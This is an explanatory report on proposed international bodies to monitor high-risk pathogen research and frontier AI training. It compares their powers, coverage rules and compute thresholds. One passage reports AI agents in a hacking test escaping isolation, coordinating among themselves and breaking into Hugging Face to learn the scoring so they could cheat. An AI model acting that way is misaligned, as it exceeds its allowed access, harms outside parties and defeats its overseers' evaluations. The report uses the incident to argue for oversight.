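# International bodies to monitor dangerous pathogen research and AI development: what they would require

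## Why pathogen research and AI training are discussed together

Some governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed international bodies to monitor experiments on microbes that could start a pandemic and the training of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The weakest proposals would have a body collect reports from states, while the strongest would let it order a laboratory or computing centre to stop. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, have already agreed to submit yearly reports. But no international body has a general power to inspect or halt the work in either field. The convention has no inspectors, and AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

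A virology laboratory and a data center do not obviously belong in the same discussion, and whether they do depends on the work done in each.

### Inside a high-containment laboratory

Pathogens are microbes that cause disease, and work on the riskier ones requires special buildings. Health authorities define four biosafety levels (BSL), and "high-containment" means the top two. Double doors separate a BSL-3 laboratory from other work areas. Its air is filtered and kept at a lower pressure than the air outside, so a leak draws air in. BSL-4 is for pathogens such as Ebola. *Decontamination Validation of the BSL-4 Chemical Disinfectant Deluge Shower System* describes the usual arrangement, in which staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply, work behind airtight doors, and treat waste to inactivate any pathogens before it leaves.

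Most of the work in BSL-4 laboratories, which have the highest level of biological containment, is medical. In *Bundibugyo Ebola Diagnostics and Global Outbreak Preparedness*, Landay and Lederman (2026) interviewed Gene Olinger, who directs the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas. He said its work includes diagnostic tests, vaccine evaluation and training new scientists. The interview took place during an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire strain of Ebola. By 7 October 2026, the outbreak had killed 4,245 people out of 8,809 confirmed cases. No vaccine against the virus was ready. When too few people are ill for a clinical trial, US regulators can license a vaccine based on animal studies, and for a virus like this one those studies require a BSL-4 laboratory. A body with the power to close these laboratories could therefore also slow the response to the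 next outbreak.

Nobody knows exactly how many high-containment laboratories exist. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States, and 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries. Other counts found 69 and 43 BSL-4 laboratories.

The disputed experiments are a small part of pathogen research. The best known concern H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds, but that did not spread between humans. In 2011 two teams had versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people in flu research. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts that Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam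 genetically engineered H5N1, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka's, at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, combined it with another flu virus, H1N1. The US National Institutes of Health funded both teams' work.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the United States had no general policy for research that might create a pandemic virus, so officials turned to an advisory board that had no authority to block anything. The board first recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two papers without certain details, for fear that someone would misuse them. In March 2012 it reversed itself and backed full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Meanwhile, the lead authors and 37 colleagues had agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

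Scientists have disagreed about these experiments ever since. In 2014, after US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1, the Cambridge Working Group urged a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included both Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work is essential, that researchers can do it safely, and that its results are too unpredictable for such an assessment to be accurate. The value of the research depends largely on whether nature could produce the virus unaided. Early study of a virus that could arise naturally may help doctors prepare. But Epstein points out that studying one that could not has little to offer, because an accident or theft at the laboratory would be about the only way for the disease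 to reach anyone.

People usually call dangerous pathogen research "gain-of-function research", which is misleading. Biologists use "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and they usually mean something harmless. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) found about 20,100 biomedical papers with the phrase in the title or abstract. Only 145 concerned work that looked dangerous by the US government's criteria, and 59 of those were reviews or commentary. Most of the research that meets the criteria seems to go by other names.

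### How developers train a large AI model

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training begins with weights set roughly at random. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model predicts the next word or fragment of a word. The software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many repetitions over a large part of everything people have written, the model predicts well enough to answer questions and write computer programs. Developers then refine it for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey by a large group of scientists, found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

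All this adjusting takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers call the total "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the same scientific survey, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* illustrates the scale with Grok 4, a model from the company xAI that took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. A 2024 iPad Pro, which can do about 38 trillion operations a second, would need some 400,000 years to do that many. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

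The chips work together on the same model and constantly pass results to one another, so engineers pack them close together. One standard cabinet, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates fixed to the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat. An AI data centre contains thousands of these cabinets, with their cooling and power supply. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, when complete, will need about as much electricity as Seattle and cost $32 billion. In mid-2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centre sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

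A finished AI model's weights are stored as a file, and whoever copies the file can run the model on a small fraction of the chips used to train it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse of these open models is especially hard to prevent or trace.

### What the two fields share

The usual argument for considering them together starts from the fact that both are dual-use. In a podcast from the US research institute RAND (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra gave the example of an AI model that reasons well about biological systems, an ability that speeds up drug discovery but could also help someone design a weapon. The ferret experiments are similar, because knowing which mutations let a flu virus spread is useful both to people who watch for those mutations in birds and to people who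 might want to engineer them into a virus. Dual use also makes inspection harder than it is for a missile silo, which has one purpose, because a virology laboratory or a cluster of chips looks much the same whatever its owner intends.

Both fields are also largely civilian. Universities, public health agencies and companies do most of the work, and they have ordinary reasons to keep outsiders away from their data, such as protecting patient privacy, unpublished research and customer information.

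A national regulator answers to people in its own country, but an epidemic can spread to others. RAND puts confirmed deaths from COVID-19 at about 7 million worldwide and deaths from the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million. Neither figure measures harm caused by laboratories. Documented laboratory accidents have been far smaller, though some have affected people well beyond the building. In Lanzhou, China, in 2019, the use of expired disinfectant let *Brucella* bacteria escape into the air, and Garbuglia and colleagues cite 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that about three quarters of the BSL-4 laboratories then in operation were in cities.

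For AI, the clearest example of harm at a distance comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, an unrelated company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it.

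Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had caused it during a test. That delay is a fair argument for outside monitoring. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and predicted that many other developers' models, including open ones, would soon be as capable. The agents obtained limited private data and nobody was hurt, so the incident is weak evidence that AI could harm people on the scale of a pandemic. It is much better evidence that a developer can lose track of what its systems are doing to other people's systems.

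The fields have also begun to overlap. On 6 August 2026 the journal *Science* published the first complete virus genomes designed by an AI model. The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria but not people. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) describe using two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn from DNA by predicting the next letter, much as a chatbot learns from text. The team had the models write thousands of new genomes based on ΦX174, a phage with 11 genes that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. It then made the DNA for nearly 300 of them and tested it in bacteria. Sixteen, about one in eighteen, produced working phages. A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a mixture of ΦX174's natural relatives failed. This is promising for medicine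 because resistance can make antibiotics ineffective.

Scientific American wrote that the advance might pose immense danger to human health, and RAND described it as a warning sign. Brian Hie, the Stanford engineer who leads the work, accepts that bad actors could use modified versions of Evo 2. But he argues, in Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), that existing pathogens are the greater risk because they are easier to get and to make. That seems right for now, since most of the designs failed even though ΦX174 is tiny and biologists have studied it for decades. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* makes a similar point about the many practical steps between a computer prediction and anything dangerous. It is less clear that Hie's argument will hold as the models improve, and anyone can already download Evo 2 for free.

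### Where the comparison breaks down

Because microbes reproduce, a thief needs only a trace of a pathogen to grow more of it. New pathogens also arise in nature, and the equipment for growing them is common in hospitals and universities. A body that wanted to monitor every place where dangerous biology could happen would have to consider thousands of rooms, and it would need to know what people had recently done at the bench in each one.

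Frontier AI training, by contrast, needs tens of thousands of scarce chips and an amount of electricity that few countries can spare. Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US generation and 2.5% of China's, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American sites accounted for about 15% of all the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide by late 2025. The cooling equipment at these sites is visible in satellite images. A body trying to find out who is training the largest models would therefore have relatively few places to check.

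This is a serious objection to a single inspectorate with a single method. It weakens once training ends, because a copied model, like a microbe, spreads with little equipment and no visible trace. Counting chips also would not have revealed what happened at Hugging Face, which grew out of a test that OpenAI believed it had contained. The problem the two fields share is mostly political, in that private or civilian work in one country creates risks for people in another who have no say in it. Checking on that work is a different technical problem in each field.

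### Four levels of power

Proposals for international bodies are easier to compare by what the body could make others do. There are four rising levels:

1. To collect reports. States or organisations send in declarations, which are formal reports of the sites, materials or activities that an agreement covers. The body compiles them and has no right to check. Biology has a limited form of this. In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to make yearly declarations, which include their maximum-containment laboratories, and the convention's support unit now compiles them without any right to check. Even so, Garbuglia and colleagues found no comprehensive international register of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories and no mandatory system for reporting accidents.
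2. To inspect. The body's staff visit a site, examine records and equipment, and question people. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than a thousand transcripts. They were there by invitation, however, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An inspectorate would come by right.
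3. To license. Certain work may not begin until the body approves it. From 2013 the United States did something close to this for experiments expected to make H5N1 transmissible among mammals: reviewers above the funding agency had to clear each proposal, and their refusal meant no grant.
4. To stop. The body can order a halt to work already under way. In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, with exceptions for urgent need. In AI the nearest example is voluntary. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the July incident and quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible.

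Each level usually depends on the ones before it, since an inspector has to know where to go and a licence has little effect if nobody checks compliance. But the order is not strict. The 2014 pause needed no inspectors because the government was funding the research and could withhold the money, though it could not stop privately funded work this way. An international body would seldom fund the research, so its power to stop any work would have to come from what states had agreed to in advance.

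## The proposed bodies and the powers each would have

States are now discussing what they might agree to, at least on AI. Almost two thirds of the leaders at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 raised the subject in their speeches, according to an internal UN count cited in Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Türkiye asked for a UN convention, Singapore for a framework convention, and Germany for mandatory testing and incident reporting. These are mostly proposals for rules, which would not by themselves give anyone the right to enter a data centre.

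Plans for specific bodies come mainly from researchers and companies. The plans differ in whom the body would bind, what those bound by it would have to report, who could enter their buildings, what the body could forbid, and who would make its decisions.

### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Any project above some threshold of capability or compute would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed a model. They wanted individual countries to decide other matters, such as what an AI may say.

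This goes well beyond what the real IAEA can do. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking the rules, but the agency cannot order a reactor to shut down. An authority that could hold back a product would have powers closer to those of a national drug regulator.

Altman returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying the world "urgently" needs such a body. Just Security reports that he wanted one that could respond rapidly as circumstances change. In May, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member. This at least partly answered the question of who decides, which the 2023 essay had left open.

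Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, describes a body that would see enough of the chip supply chain to know where the biggest data centres are. Its inspectors would visit them to check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody was taking model weights out on a thumb drive, and would also audit the AI systems themselves. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues for a UN technical presence where companies build frontier models. Britain and the United States already test such models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 members of the UN should go without the same assurance.

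Accascina cites the founding of the IAEA in 1957 as the precedent. The agency gained the right to check all of a country's nuclear material later, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, and only in countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are among the five states that the treaty allows to have these weapons, and those five accept inspections only at the civilian sites they choose to offer. An IAEA for AI would therefore have to do its most important work in countries where the IAEA has the fewest inspection rights.

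### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed plan starts from those two countries. In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop the advance of general-purpose AI, potentially for decades, while letting people go on using existing models. In outline:

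- Articles I and II contain the central promise. No party may build superintelligence or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. The text defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build it.
- Article III creates an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate monitoring.
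- Article IV bans the largest training runs, starting at about a five-hundredth of the compute that went into Grok 4. Before a medium-sized run, the developer must show its code and data to the technical body, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve in writing. The technical body can pause a run that looks worrying.
- Article V gives parties 120 days to move all but small clusters of AI chips into declared facilities. Companies may keep ownership of them.
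- Article VI puts chip factories under monitoring and presumes that any sale of AI chips to a country outside the treaty will be refused.
- Article VII provides for continuous checks on what the chips are doing. Operators must switch off any that the inspectors cannot verify.
- Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make general AI more capable, or training easier to hide. For the prohibited part, even teaching and publishing would be illegal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.
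- Article X protects whistleblowers, with asylum if they need it, and allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites at another state's request. Articles XI and XII deal with disputes and with action against violators.

The restrictions on research are the part of the draft most likely to alarm scientists. The draft justifies them on the grounds that better methods have been cutting the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could do the same job with less than a two-hundredth of the computing power, and a limit on training runs would soon have to cover ordinary computers. If the trend is even roughly right, a body that can only count chips would eventually become ineffective.

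Under the draft's voting rules, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own suspected sites. The draft partly makes up for this. Both countries would have inspectors at declared sites and receive everything the technical body learns, and they could go on watching each other with satellites and spies. But each could still veto an inspection of a secret project, which is what the other worries about most.

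Countries other than the United States and China would give up more and have less say in decisions. A developer in India or France would need American and Chinese approval for a medium-sized training run, even though its own government might have no vote. In return, membership would be the only legitimate way to own large numbers of AI chips, and the council members would pay the regular budget. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets. They also write that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

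### Monitoring first, inspectors second

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, a group connected with Uppsala University, considered what an inspectorate should look like if states signed an agreement. Their June 2026 paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, reviews 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In two-country treaties, the states inspected each other 95% of the time, while in treaties with many members, an organisation's own inspectors did the inspecting 47% of the time. Organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

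The group therefore recommends a new organisation with three layers. The first is a Global AI Monitoring Network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any readings companies volunteered. The second is visits by inspectors, who would go routinely to the most important sites and to others when the data looked odd or a member asked. The third is a challenge inspection, which an anomaly in the computing data would trigger automatically. The group wants an automatic trigger because states have been reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally.

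The figures record what negotiators chose, not how well it worked. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties did not use institutional inspectors. The automatic trigger is the best idea in the plan, and perhaps the hardest to persuade governments to accept. It removes the veto that the draft treaty deliberately preserves, and governments would be agreeing to admit inspectors because of an algorithm's alarm.

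### Standards without inspectors

Robert Trager, who co-directs the AI governance programme at the Oxford Martin School, thinks a binding treaty on the pace of AI is unlikely for now. In *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) proposes a body that would set safety standards, check whether each country had put them into law, certify the countries that had, and publicly name those that had not. It would not send inspectors to companies. The standards might prohibit models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision.

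The model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. It assesses governments rather than sending experts into banks. It puts governments that fall short on a grey list or a black list, and members apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that breaks the rules can face fines in the billions, so many banks stop doing business in those countries. The task force has 40 members, but about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

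Members of the AI body would refuse to trade with countries that regulate AI badly. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials. Trager thinks such a body could be running within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did.

This resembles a plan that Trager and several colleagues published in 2023, in which an International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions and states would back its decisions with their own trade rules. The plan covered only civilian AI, partly in the hope that methods tested there might later help with military systems.

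Both versions reduce the need for trust, because anyone can look up whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. It is harder to see whether the companies comply. Trager proposes that the body collect data from the firms that supply computing power, and arrange for leading developers to share information directly. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a standards body could ask for evidence of what developers do as well as copies of the law.

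Another difficulty with the lists is that blacklisting hurts a country that needs the banks more than they need it. With AI, the country most in need of checking may be the United States. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all depend on it for their defence, so they seem unlikely to cut off its chip supplies over a weak reporting law.

In July 2025 China proposed a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The version set out on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, would be a treaty body with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. It would also help transfer technology between countries, which would appeal to states that have few chips and little reason to join a body that only imposes limits.

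### Proposals for biology

No government or major institute has proposed anything for pathogen research as detailed as the draft AI treaty. In September 2020, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan proposed to the UN General Assembly an International Agency for Biological Safety that would build on the Biological Weapons Convention and answer to the Security Council. He has repeated the proposal since. The 2020 speech did not say whether the agency could enter a laboratory or forbid an experiment. Because the agency would answer to the Security Council, Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France could each veto any decision to act on its findings. In 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to verify the same convention but did not name a body to do it.

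The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, has proposed a narrower body, the Joint Assessment Mechanism, which would sit in the UN Secretary-General's office and investigate serious outbreaks of unknown origin. At present, the World Health Organization (WHO) investigates outbreaks that look natural, and the Secretary-General can send a team when a state alleges that someone used a biological weapon. An outbreak that might have started with a laboratory accident fits neither arrangement well, and asking the Secretary-General to send a team amounts to an accusation. The new body would be able to investigate without anyone first having to allege a crime.

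This would fill a gap, but the Secretary-General cannot force a country to give investigators access. After an international team convened by the WHO visited Wuhan in early 2021, the organisation's director-general said that its members had had trouble getting raw data. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that it still could not exclude a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19, partly because China had not supplied information it had requested. A new mechanism with the same rights of access would probably have met the same refusal, though it could have started sooner and its request could have caused less offence.

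### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What they would report | Who could enter | What it could forbid | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leaders' "IAEA for AI" (2023) | Projects above a threshold of capability or compute | Possibly compute and energy use | The authority's inspectors | Deployment beyond set limits | Left open; in 2026 OpenAI favoured US leadership with China inside |
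| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | Member states and everyone under their jurisdiction | Chips, chip transfers, medium-sized training runs | Technical body staff, American and Chinese inspectors | Large training runs, some research, unverified chip use | United States and China by consensus |
| Three-layer inspectorate, Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Members of a future AI treaty | Power, chip export and cloud data | The organisation's inspectors | Whatever the treaty banned | The organisation, with automatic triggers |
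| Standards body, Trager | States, which then regulate companies | Their laws, plus data from computing firms and developers | Nobody | Nothing directly; members restrict trade | Participating states |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, Völkerrechtsblog | Member states | Evidence of compliance | Left open | Left open | Member governments, with advice from experts and civil society |
| International Agency for Biological Safety | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open | Answers to the UN Security Council |
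| Joint Assessment Mechanism | Nobody | Outbreak data that states agree to share | Investigators, if the host state consents | Nothing | UN Secretary-General's office |

### How much power to ask for

Arguments about mandates often confuse how many subjects a body covers with how much power it has over them. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil objects to broad coverage because AI raises different problems in different fields, and a single agency for all of them would have to manage the competing priorities of a divided UN membership. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that hopes for one global AI institution had faded within a year of the 2023 proposals, and that many people now expected several overlapping ones. Neither point counts against a body with strong powers over one subject. The OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons, is roughly such a body.

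The better argument for limited powers is that mistakes do less harm. A body that only collects reports can waste people's time, whereas one that can close laboratories might delay a vaccine. Governments can also set up a body with limited powers quickly and without their parliaments ratifying a treaty, which matters a lot if the danger is near.

Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that testing models before release and controlling exports are far too weak to address the threat of extinction, and that only an international ban would be enough. Voluntary restraint has a weakness even if one doesn't share that fear. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A single company that paused alone would have even less reason to think it had made anyone safer. A strong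 international body could make restraint worthwhile by showing each side that the other had also stopped.

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of these designs. A network that watched power use and chip shipments would probably have missed it, and a duty to report incidents would have produced no report until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The draft treaty would have banned the training run that produced such a model, but also nearly every other frontier model. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes an intermediate design, in which inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres and can question them. Inspectors with access to the agents' messages might have caught the plan early, although OpenAI's own staff had that access and did not.

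In June 1946 the United States proposed an international nuclear authority with more power than the Soviet Union would accept. It would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, and licensed and inspected the rest. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto. The plan failed, and in 1949 the Soviets tested a bomb of their own. The draft AI treaty avoids Baruch's mistake by giving the two strongest countries a veto over nearly everything, but this means that neither can force an inspection on the other. The treaty would require much less than the near-universal surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in 2019 as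 a possible defence against catastrophic technologies.

One compromise is to start with few powers and add more later. Trager presents a standards body as a foundation for further measures, and the draft treaty comes with a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building. The IAEA grew this way. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that routine checks had missed, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a much broader form of inspection for states willing to accept it. Russia's admission in 1992 that the Soviet Union had kept up a germ weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention was a comparable shock, but it did not lead to an inspectorate.

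## Deciding which experiments and which computers are covered

Whatever powers states give a body, they also have to agree on what it covers. If the rules are too broad, the body will spend its time on harmless work, including most gain-of-function research, and if they are too narrow, it will miss dangerous experiments or training runs. The rules that are easiest to check also tend to be poor at identifying dangerous work.

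### Lists of pathogens

The simplest rule is a list of pathogens, with registration required only for people who work with them. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold certain microbes and toxins, works roughly like this. Scientists can easily tell whether the rule applies to them, and an inspector can check the contents of a freezer against the list.

But a list can include only what its writers have thought of. The virus that causes COVID-19 was on no list in early 2019 because nobody knew it existed. Criteria for adding pathogens can also be too narrow. US reviewers used to concentrate on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported on a draft proposal to consider less deadly pathogens too, because COVID-19 devastated the world by spreading easily despite its low fatality rate.

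Regularly updating a list of dangerous microbes would help with newly discovered ones, but not with invented ones. A Stanford team used AI-written genomes to make phages that did not exist in nature, and a dangerous virus made the same way might not match anything on the list. A list of microbes alone also doesn't distinguish testing patients for a virus from trying to make it spread faster.

### Outcomes: the US policy of July 2026

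The newest American rules define dangerous research by what might come out of it. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaces a mainly list-based approach with a "risk-based" one. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and an experiment has to meet two tests to count. The first is that it seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, or carries a substantial risk of doing so:

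1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it, or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The second test is whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences". Examples include a surge of patients that stops the health system from working properly, or trade losses in an important farm product. The first outcome explicitly includes mirror organisms, which would be microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. They are still hypothetical, so a list of existing pathogens could not include them.

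The policy also has a middle category, "potential" dangerous research, which can get federal money only if an independent review panel concludes that it does not meet the full definition. A legal analysis on Mondaq (2026) points out that funding therefore depends heavily on the difference between "dangerous" and "potential". Work is dangerous if it carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and potentially dangerous if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy does not define "substantial risk" and gives no numerical threshold for either phrase.

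Taken literally, the first test covers a lot of ordinary biology. A biological agent is any microbe that can harm any living organism. That seems to include phages, which kill bacteria, and changing which bacteria a phage infects is the fifth outcome on the list. Only the second test excludes most phage medicine. Virologists also change a virus's hosts when they adapt human viruses to mice to test vaccines. Whether that counts would depend on the virus and on who was judging.

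The lead scientist must state in writing which category a project belongs to, and the review panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. A scientist who realises partway through that an experiment may be dangerous has to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that violate the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. According to Mondaq's analysis, they could also face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

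Many scientists dislike the policy. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter rules worry about the vague wording. Epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, one of those supporters, thinks the result could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he gave the previous policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than what came before.

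The American Society for Microbiology complains that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high and the boundary between the two categories is ambiguous. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, answers that no number of lists could cover everything biologists might devise. He adds that the seven categories are not new, since most appeared in the Fink report, an influential American study from 2004.

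He is right about lists, but the Fink report proposed its categories as reasons to review an experiment, whereas the new policy uses them to ban one. Vague wording does much more harm under the new policy, because a laboratory that misjudges what the categories cover can lose its funding for five years rather than just face an extra review.

Federal agencies are supposed to resolve these doubts by issuing guidance, which one section of the policy requires within 120 days and another within 180. Until they have issued it and the reviews are running, an earlier suspension of all federally funded "potential" research stays in force, so funded projects whose status is uncertain must stop.

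An international body that copied this definition would face two further problems. The policy relies on the government's power as a funder, so it can only "strongly encourage" institutions without federal funding to follow it. It also does not cover purely computational work unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. A team could therefore design a dangerous virus with an AI model and come under the rules only when it proposed to make the virus.

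### Purpose: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention uses a third kind of line, the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the convention prohibits all relevant items unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A vaccine maker may keep some anthrax, but a tonne of dried spores would be a violation because no vaccine needs that much. The criterion also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, so new science does not make it obsolete.

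Inspectors cannot measure intentions, and the amount of anthrax a laboratory holds may not reveal them, because a weapons programme in its early stages may need no more material than a vaccine project. The criterion also permits dangerous research with a peaceful aim. It allows the experiments that started the dispute, because Fouchier and Kawaoka were studying how flu might become a pandemic, which is a permitted purpose.

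The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem by using a purpose test to determine what is illegal and lists of chemicals to determine what states must declare. A body for biology could similarly use lists and outcomes to decide who must report, and purpose to decide what counts as a weapon. A gap in the list would then mean a missed report, but it would not make a weapon legal. States that also wanted to stop dangerous peaceful research would still need an outcome test, with all the disputes it brings.

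### Limits on compute

Rules for AI usually start with a numerical threshold for deciding which models they cover. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Exceeding the threshold does not make a model illegal, but the developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

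The draft superintelligence treaty would be far stricter. Scher and colleagues propose these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The last rule exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of their weights are public, so nobody can stop people from running them, but a treaty could still prevent large modifications. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is three times the treaty's limit but less than a third of the EU law's threshold.

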